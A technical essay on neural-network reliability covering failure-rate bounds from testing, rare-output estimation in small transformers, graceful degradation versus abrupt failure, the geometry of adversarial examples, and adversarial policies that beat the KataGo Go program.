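*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) reports two earlier findings about how transformers learn parity. The loss oscillates strongly when certain key weights change slightly, so gradient descent has no steady slope to follow. When a transformer did learn parity, its fully connected layers had memorised which totals are even and which are odd.

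Such memorisation becomes harder as strings get longer. If attention averages the bits of an n-bit string, the next layer receives the share of 1s, which changes by only 1/n when the number of 1s changes by one. The answer has to switch at each of these steps. With a required margin of 1/4 on each side, the output must change by at least 1/2 over a distance of 1/n, so the slope must be at least n/2, or 500 for strings of 1,000 bits.

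A network that fails to learn parity is wrong on about half of all strings, so twenty random tests will almost certainly expose it. Random tests are much less useful for functions such as comparison or addition, where an incomplete rule is right on nearly all inputs.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose a network fails with probability p on each independent random test. It passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

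p = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

This is the 95% upper bound after n tests without a failure. If the true failure rate were higher, the chance of n clean tests would be less than 5%. After a million clean tests, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as about 3 per million. The limit of 3.69 per million for the adding networks is higher because it comes from a two-sided interval, which uses 2.5% instead of 5%.

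At 3 failures per million, a system that answers a billion questions a day would give 3,000 wrong answers daily. To lower the bound on the failure rate to one in a billion, testers would need three billion tests without a failure.

The bound also relies on conditions that are easy to break:

- **The inputs must come from the distribution in use.** If some inputs are up to r times as common in use as in the test, the bound rises to 3r/n. For equal 32-bit numbers, r could be in the hundreds of millions.
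- **The tests must not have been used to choose the network.** Suppose that 46 networks all have a true error rate of 3 per million. The chance that at least one of them passes a million tests is 91%, and a developer who keeps only that one will overestimate its reliability.

A structured test can check a known weakness with far fewer runs than random testing. A thousand tests without a failure on pairs of equal 32-bit numbers put an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate for such pairs. Since these pairs make up only one in 4.3 billion random inputs, they then add less than one in a trillion to the overall error rate. Random testing would need more than four trillion runs to establish the same bound. But a structured test covers only the weaknesses its designers thought of.

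### Estimating failures too rare to sample

When the failure probability p is far below 1/n, n random samples usually contain no failures, so they cannot distinguish a probability of 10^(−10) from one of 10^(−20). Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for methods that could. They estimated how often a particular token receives the highest score in small transformers with one, two or four layers, using eight kinds of random input, including Python code and English words.

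They ran each model on 2^32 inputs, or about 4.3 billion, to establish the true probabilities. They then selected tokens with probabilities between 10^(−9) and 10^(−5) and allowed each method only about 65,000 model runs.

Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the event more likely and then corrects for the change. If inputs that cause an event of probability 10^(−6) become 10,000 times as likely, about 1 sample in 100 produces the event, and each occurrence counts for 1/10,000. One method adjusts each input position separately, according to how much each possible token raises the target's score. The other takes a random walk through complete inputs, favouring those that give the target a high score.

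The other two methods do not search for inputs that cause the event. One records the model's internal state on each of the 65,000 random inputs, splits each state into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This yields about 4.3 billion artificial states, and the method counts how many would produce the target. It works well only if the two parts are statistically independent. The other method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

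Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which is zero for a perfect estimate and penalises underestimates more than overestimates. The average scores were:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined internal states | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
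| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant guess stands in for ordinary sampling, which almost never draws one of these events within the budget. All four methods beat it, but not by much. A score of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate 3.8 times too low or 11 times too high.

These scores also make the methods look somewhat better than they would in practice. The formula is undefined for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to known true probabilities. Someone estimating an unknown failure rate could not make this adjustment.

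Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replaced the score with one that remains finite at zero and has an adjustable penalty for underestimates. They also introduced a method that splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. A probability of 10^(−9), for example, is roughly the product of thirty probabilities of 1/2. The method works on the model's internal states:

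1. Draw many states from a distribution fitted to those that real inputs produce.
2. For each state, measure how far the target token's score is above or below the best other score.
3. Discard the states with the lowest results and replace them with copies of the rest.
4. Move the states at random, rejecting any move that takes one back below the current threshold.
5. Raise the threshold and repeat until the target wins, then multiply together the shares of states that survived each round.

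The best method depended on how heavily each kind of error was penalized. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new method came first for the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombination for the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, recombination did better because it tended to overestimate. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, a weakness the fitted curve had partly hidden.

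The new method can reach internal states that no actual text would produce, and its errors varied widely between tokens. The reference values are also uncertain, because an event with probability 10^(−9) occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion samples. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not a certificate of safety.

Both papers cover only single output tokens, inputs made of independently chosen tokens, and models of at most four layers. Neither measures how often a network gets a task such as addition wrong. In principle, a wrong answer could serve as the rare event wherever software can check answers, but importance sampling would still have to find failing inputs, much as an opponent would. Wu and Hilton give an example where this is infeasible. If a model computes a cryptographic hash, nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output, but it is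 easy to estimate that output's probability by treating the hash as random. They are also still interested in methods based on internal states because these could provide new ways to make a rare output less likely, whereas importance sampling essentially leads back to the established practice of training on failing inputs.

### A tiny error rate with an almost certain error

If a network produces many outputs at once, an average over outputs can hide failures even when they occur on most inputs. Li and colleagues give an extreme example, a layer that calculates the AND of every pair of stored yes-or-no features. In one case, 1,024 of the 1,024^4 (about 1.1 trillion) features are active, and the layer has about 6 × 10^23 outputs. In simulations, at least one output was wrong on 85% of draws. The expected number of wrong outputs was 427, a fraction of only 7.1 × 10^(−22).

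The fraction is so small because nearly every pair contains no active feature, and the layer easily produces the correct answer, 0, for such pairs. A layer that always answered 0 would be wrong on all 523,776 pairs of active features in every draw, yet its fraction of wrong outputs would be 8.7 × 10^(−19). When Li and colleagues cut the layer's stored list to 60% of its length, the layer made errors in every draw and the fraction was 4.1 × 10^(−18). That error rate is almost five times that of always answering 0, but it would still look negligible.

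The layer's weights are random and untrained, and each draw chooses new weights as well as a new input, so the 85% is not the failure rate of one fixed network.

Li and colleagues distinguish four requirements for such a layer. If k features out of m are active, and ln k is much smaller than ln m, the list must have roughly the following length:

| Requirement | What it protects | Threshold at the midpoint | Best threshold |
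|---|---|---|---|
| The fraction of wrong outputs tends to 0 | A typical output | Much more than k | Much more than k |
| The chance of any wrong output tends to 0 | A typical input | 8k ln m | 2k ln m |
| The expected number of wrong outputs tends to 0 | The total cost, if every error adds to it | 16k ln m | 4k ln m |
| Every output is right on every input | Every input, including one chosen to cause failure | In proportion to k² ln m | Not given |

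An error rate averaged over outputs measures the first requirement, which does not depend on the number of features. If one wrong output would spoil a calculation, no requirement weaker than the second is useful.

Sampling can also badly misjudge the expected number of errors, because a single rare draw can contain a huge number of them. In a case with 1,024^64 features, all 4,096 simulated draws were correct, although the exact expected number of errors was about 2.8 × 10^19. By the 3/n rule, those error-free draws limit the chance of failure to about 0.07%, but they don't limit how many outputs can fail together.

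Computing pairwise ANDs does not inherently require such errors. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) construct a network that computes them without any error, provided that the number of active features stays below a fixed limit. The number of neurons it needs is roughly proportional to √m′ · log m′, where m′ is the number of outputs. Its weights are designed to keep the stored features from interfering with one another, while the layer that Li and colleagues study stores them in random directions.

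## How this pattern differs from graceful degradation

A neural network can degrade gracefully and still show bimodal error. The old claim that networks degrade gracefully is about damage and noise, and it holds that small faults cause only small losses. Bimodal error depends on where an input lies relative to the decision boundaries, and most of the failures described so far occur in undamaged networks on clean inputs.

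### A claim from the 1980s

The claim is closely associated with Rumelhart and McClelland's *Parallel distributed processing* (1986), a two-volume work on neural networks as models of the mind. In the opening chapter, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton describe a simulated memory of two gangs, the Jets and the Sharks. Each man has a unit connected to units for properties such as his gang, age and occupation. Activating some of the property units activates the units for men with those properties, and the unit for the best match becomes the most active.

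One wrong property in a question weakens the match but often leaves the right man ahead. The chapter notes an exception when the error makes the question fit someone else better. For example, Ken is the only Shark in his 20s. If a question describes him by gang and age but wrongly lists his gang as the Jets, nine Jets match both properties and Ken matches only the age.

The chapter also describes a smaller network that links the sight of an object to its smell, using four input and four output units. The sight of a rose is the pattern (+1, −1, −1, +1), and each input contributes a quarter of every output. As one, two and then three input units fail, every output keeps its correct sign but falls to 0.75, 0.5 and then 0.25 of its full strength. A readout that used only the signs would return the exact smell of a rose until the last unit failed.

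The same weights can also store the sight and smell of a steak. The steak's sight pattern, (−1, +1, −1, +1), differs from the rose's in the first two positions. Changing those positions gradually turns one into the other:

| Input | Share of the rose's smell in the output | Share of the steak's smell |
|---|---|---|
| +1, −1, −1, +1 (rose) | 1 | 0 |
| 0, −1, −1, +1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| −1, −1, −1, +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
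| −1, 0, −1, +1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| −1, +1, −1, +1 (steak) | 0 | 1 |

The blend changes in equal steps, but the signs of the outputs do not. They match the smell of a rose exactly in the second row and the smell of a steak exactly in the fourth. In the middle row, the outputs that should distinguish the two smells are zero.

An experimenter can measure performance while varying the damage to the network, the noise in the input, and the input's distance from a decision boundary. A network may tolerate a fair amount of damage and noise on inputs far from a boundary, yet switch abruptly from one answer to another as a noise-free input crosses a boundary.

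### Fodor and Pylyshyn's reply

Many psychologists saw graceful degradation as a reason to prefer neural networks to programs that apply explicit rules to symbols. *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) lists two versions of this argument. One is that brain damage usually worsens performance gradually, whereas conventional computers are very sensitive to damage. The other is that people who cannot do a task perfectly still do something reasonable, whereas a program may do nothing if no rule matches.

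They reply that resistance to damage depends on a system's physical construction, not on whether it uses rules. A conventional memory can also spread each item over many physical locations, and spreading an item over many units of a network gives no protection if those units are all in the damaged area.

They reply that a program could handle unfamiliar tasks by activating each rule to a degree that depends on how closely its conditions are met. They concede that the rule-based models of their time might be unable to degrade gracefully, but see no reason to think this is true of all rule-based models.

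*Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn's paper, attributes graceful degradation to soft constraint satisfaction, in which many weak preferences jointly determine an answer and none is decisive. This explains the gang example well, but it also supports part of Fodor and Pylyshyn's point, because a rule system with soft matching can fail gradually, while a network that has learned a sharp internal step, as the trained adders did for carries, can fail abruptly.

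### Damage before and after the readout

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, calculated how far lost units can change a network's output. Their simplest case is a network with one layer of units, each of which outputs a number between 0 and 1. The network's output is a weighted sum of these numbers. Let w be the size of the largest weight in that sum and e the network's largest error before any damage. If f units stop working and output 0, then:

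1. Each lost unit removes its own output times its weight, which is at most w.
2. Together, the lost units change the network's output by at most f · w.
3. The error on any input is therefore at most e + f · w.

A network that must stay within an error of ε can thus lose up to (ε − e)/w units. This bound is tight in the worst case, because the lost units may all have the largest weights, be fully active on the same input, and shift the output in the same direction.

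In a network with L layers, losing f units in layer l can change the output by at most

f · w_(L+1) · (K · N_(l+1) · w_(l+1)) · … · (K · N_L · w_L).

Here K is the steepest slope of a unit, N_j is the number of working units in layer j, w_j is the size of the largest weight into layer j, and w_(L+1) is the size of the largest weight into the output. Suppose a two-layer network has 100 units in its second layer, with K = 1/4, w_2 = 0.1 and w_3 = 0.01. Losing a unit in the second layer changes the output by at most 0.01, but losing one in the first can change it by 0.25 × 100 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.025.

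These bounds grow steadily with the number of lost units, which is graceful degradation in its purest form. A readout changes the picture. Suppose that w is 0.01 in a one-layer network, that the undamaged output is 7.1 and the correct answer 7, and that every lost unit pushes the output up by the full 0.01:

| Units lost | Output | Answer after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.10 | 7 |
| 20 | 7.30 | 7 |
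| 39 | 7.49 | 7 |
| 41 | 7.51 | 8 |

The first 39 losses have no visible effect, but two more change the answer by a whole unit. On another input, where the undamaged output is 7.45, six losses are enough to change the answer by that much.

Accuracy over many inputs can still fall smoothly even when each answer is either exactly right or wrong by a whole unit. Damage that shifts outputs by at most s can change only the answers whose margin is s or less. If the margins vary widely, each additional lost neuron spoils only a few more answers. But if nearly all the margins are about 0.4, most answers can fail at about the same level of damage.

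El Mhamdi and Guerraoui also assume that the correct answer is a continuous function of the input, so e can be small everywhere. If the correct answer jumps, e is at least half the height of the jump even before any unit fails. Damage still changes the output by at most f · w, but inputs close enough to the jump have almost no margin for that change.

Experiments on large models show that the damage depends heavily on which units are lost. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that language models can collapse when a few critical units stop working. But switching off 1,000 units in other components, such as the attention blocks, caused only moderate changes, even when the researchers chose the ones they ranked most important.

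*Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) describes both gradual and sudden decline in two models that process images and text. As the researchers switched off more critical units, the models' language first became poorer and then, at a threshold, collapsed into repeated fragments such as "and, and". LLaVA collapsed at step 5 of this procedure and InstructBLIP at about step 1,200. The bound allows for such differences because it depends on the largest weights. A network in which a few units have very large effects can withstand random damage but still fail when it loses those units.

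### Noise and the cliff effect

As a television signal weakens, an analogue picture gradually gets worse, while a digital picture stays perfect for much longer and then disappears almost at once. Engineers call this abrupt failure the cliff effect.

Error correction makes the change from success to failure abrupt. Suppose a receiver can repair up to 50 wrong bits in a block of 1,000, and each bit has the same independent chance of being wrong. If that chance is 3%, the receiver loses fewer than one block in 1,000. At 5% it loses nearly half the blocks, and at 7% it loses about 99%.

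Neural networks that clean up noisy inputs can have the same kind of threshold. *Neural Networks Built from Unreliable Components* (Karbasi, Salavati and colleagues, 2013) describes a memory that restores stored patterns after noise has changed some of their elements. Groups of units check whether the pattern satisfies certain equations, and each group can correct one error. The groups overlap, so one group's correction can leave a neighbouring group with only one error, which that group can then correct. This chain of corrections works only while errors are sparse enough for some groups to start it.

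The units were also noisy. When its inputs have no errors, a checking unit makes a false report only if its own noise exceeds a threshold ψ. If the noise is spread evenly between −ν and ν, the probability of a false report is 0 when ν is at most ψ and (ν − ψ)/ν otherwise. With a threshold of 0.5, noise of up to 0.5 never causes a false report, but noise of up to 0.6 causes one 17% of the time.

In simulations with 400 pattern units, the memory's final error rate was negligible until input noise passed a certain level, then grew. A little internal noise sometimes improved the results because it could free the correction process when it was stuck.

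The cliff effect and bimodal error both arise when a system turns continuous quantities into discrete answers. The cliff effect appears as noise increases, and past the cliff nearly every block fails, whatever its content. Bimodal error can occur without any noise and affects only particular inputs. A stronger signal moves a television away from the cliff, but it would not help a network that has learned to carry through only one column.

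Broadcasters can also make reception fail more gradually by sending a basic picture in a robust layer and finer detail in a more fragile one. A weak signal then yields a poorer picture instead of none. This works because a blurred picture is still useful to a viewer.

### Small in digits, large in value

Whether a failure looks graceful also depends on how one measures it. Suppose the correct answer to a sum is 1000:

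| Answer given | Wrong digits | Error in value |
|---|---|---|
| 1001 | 1 | 1 |
| 2000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0999 | 4 | 1 |

If the correct answer is 1000, the output 0999 has four wrong digits, while 1001 and 2000 have one each. In value, however, 0999 and 1001 are both off by 1, and 2000 is off by 1000. Exact match counts all three as wrong.

Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, found errors like the one in the second row. They trained small transformers on numbers of up to five digits and tested them on longer ones. One network got 57% of 20-digit sums exactly right. Its wrong answers usually had only a few wrong digits, which is a mild failure by digit count, but the errors were concentrated in the first two digits. If only the first digit of a 20-digit answer is wrong, and it is off by 1, 95% of the digits are correct but the error is 10^19,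 at least a tenth of the correct value.

Almost all the failures involved at least three carries, including two in a row. This is weak evidence that carries caused them, since about 98% of random 20-digit sums meet both conditions. More carries or longer runs of them made no further difference, so the network's errors differ from those of the Neural GPU, which failed once carries became long enough. The unfamiliar length of the numbers may have mattered more.

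### Networks that stay roughly right

There is good evidence that some networks fail mildly. In *What is my math transformer doing?*, Charton (2022) trained transformers on problems about matrices, which are square tables of numbers that describe how to stretch and rotate space. A symmetric matrix stretches space along perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, by factors called eigenvalues. One network had to find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of 5 × 5 symmetric matrices.

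The model's answers passed a test with a 5% tolerance for 92.0% of matrices, but the eigenvalues were within 1% of the correct ones for 99.9%. Even for 6 × 6 matrices, where only 43% of answers passed, the eigenvalues were within 1% for 99.6%. Most failures occurred because the predicted eigenvectors were not quite perpendicular. In 90% of them, at least one angle was off by more than 0.03 radians, or about 1.7 degrees. Charton had seen the same pattern in *Linear algebra with transformers* (2021).

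Another network predicted the inverse of a matrix M, the matrix that undoes M. One test multiplies the network's answer P by M and checks whether the product is close to the identity matrix, which leaves everything unchanged. By this test, 89.0% of the answers were right to within 5%. But when Charton compared P directly with the true inverse, 98.2% of the same answers were within 5%, and 99.6% were within 25%.

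The two tests can give very different results. Suppose M multiplies one coordinate by 1 and another by 0.01, so its inverse multiplies them by 1 and 100. If the network's output P multiplies them by 2 and 100, its total error is 1 out of 101, or about 1%. But applying M and then P doubles the first coordinate, so the product differs from the identity by 1 out of 2, or 50%.

Such disagreements are likely when a matrix stretches some directions much more than others. The condition number is the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest, and it is 100 in this example. It averaged 15.8 for the matrices that Charton's network inverted correctly and 640.5 for those it got wrong. A rule that predicted success whenever the condition number was below 62 was right 98.0% of the time.

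These failures also cluster near matrices that have no inverse because they flatten some direction completely. Most of the answers there are still close to the true inverse, so a cluster of failures near a boundary does not by itself show that the errors are large.

### Mild and severe errors on the same task

Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, found both kinds of error in networks trained on one task. The task starts with an odd number n, repeatedly replaces it with (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even, then halves that until it is odd. Starting from 53, this gives 80, then 40, 20, 10 and 5. They trained 56 transformers to give the final number directly, each using a different number base from 2 to 57.

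All the networks were nearly perfect on some classes of input and almost always wrong on the others. The classes depended on how many times each of the two steps had to repeat, and the networks learned shorter repetitions first. The base-27 network reached 71% accuracy. When the first step occurred only once, it handled up to three halvings and answered as if there were three whenever more were needed. For 53, which needs four, this would give 10 instead of 5. About three quarters of this network's errors were too large by a factor of exactly 2 or another small power of 2.

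The base-24 network was right on 99.7% of inputs. About half the digits in its wrong answers were incorrect, but 93% of these answers were within 3% of the correct value, and 46% were within 0.1%. In one case, two of the ten digits were wrong, but both were in the middle, so the answer was off by only about 1.5 million out of 13 trillion. By contrast, the wrong digits that Jelassi and colleagues found were mostly at the front, where they affect the value most.

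The number of repetitions explains which inputs failed much better than closeness to a boundary in value does. For instance, the base-24 network was never right when the first step had to occur 11 or more times, which is the case for only one odd number in 1,024. Closeness in value does not explain the failures because the correct answer jumps almost everywhere, as it does for 49, 53 and 57, whose answers are 37, 5 and 43.

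### What makes a failure mild

How a network's errors behave depends partly on how smoothly the correct answer varies with the input. Adding a symmetric matrix E to a symmetric matrix A shifts each eigenvalue of A by at most the spectral norm of E, which is the largest factor by which E stretches any vector. A network that represents A slightly wrongly can therefore still find nearly correct eigenvalues.

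Eigenvectors have no such protection when two eigenvalues are almost equal. The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1.001) has eigenvectors along the coordinate axes, but the matrix with rows (1, 0.001) and (0.001, 1) has eigenvectors at 45 degrees to the axes. This may be partly why Charton's networks had more trouble with eigenvectors than with eigenvalues.

Errors also tend to be larger when the computation includes a discrete choice. A network can halve a number three times or four times, but not three and a half, so a wrong count changes the result by a factor of at least 2. A carry is also a discrete choice, and the size of the error from a wrong carry depends on the column that receives it.

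Whether a small error is mild depends on how the answer is used. An estimate of a distance may be good enough if only its first three digits are right, but a wrong digit anywhere in an account number can send money to a stranger.

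## Inputs chosen by an adversary

A failure rate measured on random inputs is a poor guide to how often a network will fail once someone searches for failures. Even if a network fails on only one random input in a million, an adversary who finds a single failing input can send it every time. When inputs consist of many numbers, geometry can make such an input much easier to find than one would expect from the failure rate.

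### Rare errors close to most inputs

Suppose an input is a list of n numbers, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Let E be the set of inputs on which the network is wrong, and let μ < 1/2 be the probability that an input is in E. How close is a typical input to E?

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a limit. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Of all sets with probability μ, a half-space has the smallest share of inputs within any given distance of it. It is therefore enough to calculate the answer for a half-space:

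1. Measure each input's position along the direction perpendicular to the flat boundary. This position has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, whatever n is.
2. The half-space has probability μ, so its boundary lies at a distance a = σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) from the centre. Here Φ(t) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below t.
3. The inputs within a distance a of the half-space are those on its side of the centre, which make up half of all inputs.
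4. Any other set E with the same probability has at least as many inputs near it. At least half of all inputs therefore lie within σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) of an error.

For μ = 10^(−6), this distance is 4.75σ. In 1,000 dimensions, a typical input is about 32σ from the centre, and two random inputs are about 45σ apart. A random change of length 32σ moves the input only about σ towards the half-space because it is spread over 1,000 directions, whereas an adversary can put the whole change into that one direction.

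Making errors rarer increases the distance very slowly. It is 7.03σ for μ = 10^(−12) and 9.26σ for μ = 10^(−20).

Harper's theorem gives a similar result for random strings of n bits, with distance measured in bit flips. Among sets of a given size, Hamming balls have the fewest strings near them. A Hamming ball contains every string within some number of flips of a central string. If the central string is all 1s, the ball contains every string with at least a certain number of 1s. The number of 1s in a random string has a mean of n/2 and a standard deviation of √n/2, so for long strings, the distance from a typical string to a ball containing a fraction μ of all strings is about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) · √n/2 flips.

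*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) calculates that if a classifier has a 1% error rate on uniformly random n-bit strings, an adversary can raise it to 50% by flipping just under 1.17√n bits per string, or about 117 bits when n is 10,000. With an error rate of 10^(−6) and 1,000-bit strings, about 75 flips are enough, whereas two random strings of that length differ in about 500 places.

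The real distance to an error can be shorter than the formula gives. Suppose a network compares two 32-bit numbers and is wrong only when they are equal. The formula gives about 25 bit flips out of 64, but two random 32-bit numbers differ in 16 places on average, so 16 flips are typically enough to make them equal. An adversary who knew the weakness would send two equal numbers.

### Where the argument stops

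Both results require some errors to exist, so they do not apply to a network that is right on every input. They show that a nearby error exists, but not that anyone can find it. They also depend on the input distribution. If inputs vary a hundred times as much in one direction as in the others, errors confined to the far end of that direction can be a hundred times as far from a typical input.

Diochnos and colleagues note that their bounds do not cover the distributions that produce images or voices. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, likewise treats a related bound for spheres as "a warning about geometry" rather than a proof that reliable image recognition is impossible.

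### Twenty million correct answers

Misclassified inputs that lie close to correctly classified ones are called adversarial examples. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), first released as *Adversarial Spheres*, studies them in a task with a known solution. Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the network has to decide which sphere the point is on.

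A ReLU network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. A search then started from random points and moved along the sphere in the direction that most increased the network's loss. On the inner sphere, it found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, the average distance to an error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where μ is the error rate. Even at an error rate of 10^(−20), the average distance in this task could be at most about 0.41. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and wherever they could measure the error rate, the distance was close to the limit for that rate. In 10 to 90 dimensions, their search found no errors in the fully trained networks.

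A simpler network shows how such rare errors arise. It squares the point's coordinates along 500 perpendicular axes, multiplies each square by a learned coefficient and adds the results. If the total is above 1, it classifies the point as "outer sphere". It classifies every point correctly if all the coefficients are between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1.

When Gilmer and colleagues trained this network on only a million points, 325 of the 500 coefficients fell outside that range. The network still made no errors on 20 million random points, and they estimated its error rate at about 10^(−20). A random point spreads its length over all the axes, so the coefficients that are too high largely cancel out those that are too low. But a point on the inner sphere that lies entirely along an axis with a coefficient of 1.1 gives a total of 1.1, and the network puts it on the wrong sphere.

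The same design learned a perfect solution with 50 million training points. When training continued from perfect coefficients in another experiment, the average loss fell, but errors appeared after 1,000 steps.

The geometric explanation worked less well for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. An ordinary network was wrong on 0.7% of images, and the average distance from an image to the nearest error was 1.3. But Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set that contained 1% of images and was an average distance of 6.59 from an image. The network's errors were therefore much closer than their frequency required.

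Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, looked at errors on images with added random noise instead. If a classifier has a flat boundary, a 1% error rate in noise with σ = 0.1 means the nearest error is 0.23 away from the original image. Each CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so typical noise of this strength moves an image by 5.54, or 24 times as far.

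Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on the larger ImageNet photo collection had errors at roughly the distances this formula predicts. This is good evidence that adversarial examples are related to errors in noise, although the researchers could only estimate the distance to the nearest error. Training on adversarial images made both less common but reduced accuracy from 85% to 55% on images with severely altered contrast.

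### A misplaced boundary or merely a close one

Ford and colleagues assume that noise never changes the correct answer. This is reasonable for a slightly grainy photograph, but not for addition, where changing one digit of an input always changes the sum. A network may therefore be right to change its answer after a small change to the input.

Diochnos and colleagues distinguish three definitions of a successful attack, which can give opposite results. In the thermostat example, where the heating should come on below 18 degrees, suppose an adversary changes the input from 17.95 to 18.05:

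| The attack succeeds if the answer at 18.05 differs from | Thermostat that switches at 18 | Thermostat that switches at 18.2 |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer at 18.05 | No | Yes |
| The thermostat's own answer at 17.95 | Yes | No |
| The correct answer at 17.95 | Yes | No |

If the room really has warmed to 18.05 degrees, only the definition in the top row identifies the faulty thermostat. If someone has tampered with the sensor and the room is still at 17.95, the definition in the bottom row applies. The thermostat with the correct boundary then gives the wrong answer for the room because its input is false.

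*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) therefore points out that some limits on robustness apply even to classifiers that make no ordinary errors. The definition in the top row is the natural choice for arithmetic and other exact rules, because under either of the others a perfect PARITY network would count as failing on every string after a single bit flip.

The isoperimetric inequality also applies to correct boundaries. Suppose that inputs are Gaussian and the correct answer is yes for half of them. Then at least 99% of inputs lie within 2.33σ of an input whose answer is yes, and at least 99% lie within 2.33σ of one whose answer is no, so at least 98% lie within 2.33σ of the boundary. This is close in 1,000 dimensions, where random inputs are about 45σ apart, but finding a failure this close to a boundary is uninformative because nearly all the successes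 are this close too.

### How slowly training can move a boundary

A network's robustness margin is the smallest distance any training input would have to move before the network got it wrong. It is measured between inputs, unlike the margin of a score.

Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied how quickly gradient descent widens this margin with just two training points, −1 with a negative label and 1 with a positive label. The network is ReLU(w₁x + b₁) − ReLU(w₂x + b₂), and its answer is the sign of the output. The largest possible robustness margin is 1, which requires the answer to switch at 0.

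After enough training, the answer switches at

x* = (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂).

The numerator approaches a constant that depends on the starting weights. The denominator grows only like ln t, where t is the number of training steps, because each adjustment shrinks exponentially as the scores improve. For almost all starting weights that already classify both points correctly with a low enough loss, the robustness margin therefore falls short of 1 by an amount proportional to 1/ln t. Halving a small shortfall requires roughly squaring the number of steps, for example from a million to a trillion.

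In a common setup, b₁ and b₂ start at zero, so the switch begins in the ideal place. Training usually moves it away, and it then returns very slowly. Smorodinsky and colleagues ran 10,000 trials with this setup, and 2,368 reached a low loss. In about 10% of those, the numerator approached a value of at least 1. The denominator would then have to reach about 100 to bring the switch within 0.01 of the ideal place, and that would take more than 10^40 steps.

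A shortfall of 0.01 would hardly matter, since the margin would still be 0.99. The result matters more as a warning against relying on extra training to correct a boundary once all the training points are classified correctly. The researchers expect larger networks to be no faster, but their proof covers only this network.

### Go programs with blind spots

Go is a board game with exact rules, in which players place stones to surround territory and capture enemy groups. The best programs are far stronger than people on average. But Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* listed blind spots for certain unusual shapes among their known weaknesses even before researchers trained opponents to exploit these programs.

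KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. The search is measured in visits, and about 64 visits per move are enough for superhuman play. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained an adversary by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but had no access to its weights.

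The adversary won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, although amateur players could beat it. In its cyclic attack, it leads KataGo to form a ring of stones, then captures the ring because KataGo misjudges the danger. One of the researchers learned the attack and beat several superhuman programs without computer help. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, lists six games in which KataGo, playing without search, lost to an adversary by 106.5 to 137.5 points.

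Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developers had already added cyclic positions to its training. Tseng and colleagues also alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds, and built a program around a vision transformer, which uses attention instead of KataGo's usual convolutional design. They then trained new adversaries against each:

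| Defence | Adversary's win rate | Visits per move by the defending program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 4,096 |
| Training on cyclic positions | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences worked well against attacks that did not change. After training on cyclic positions, KataGo never lost to the original adversary in the tests. But further training of that adversary, using 8% as much computation as the defence, raised its win rate to 92%. The program that had been through nine rounds lost 81% of games to another new adversary at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits, so more search can help considerably.

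Most of the successful new attacks were still cyclic. People find the variants about equally easy to defend against, but what the networks learned from one variant did not transfer to others. This looks more like a missing general concept than a slightly misplaced boundary. The vision transformer also lost, so convolution is not the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that trains against an equally strong copy of itself may rarely explore cyclic positions.

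Another attack on KataGo involves no ring. KataGo gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then prevents it from recapturing. The network's input includes which moves this rule forbids, but KataGo still makes the mistake.

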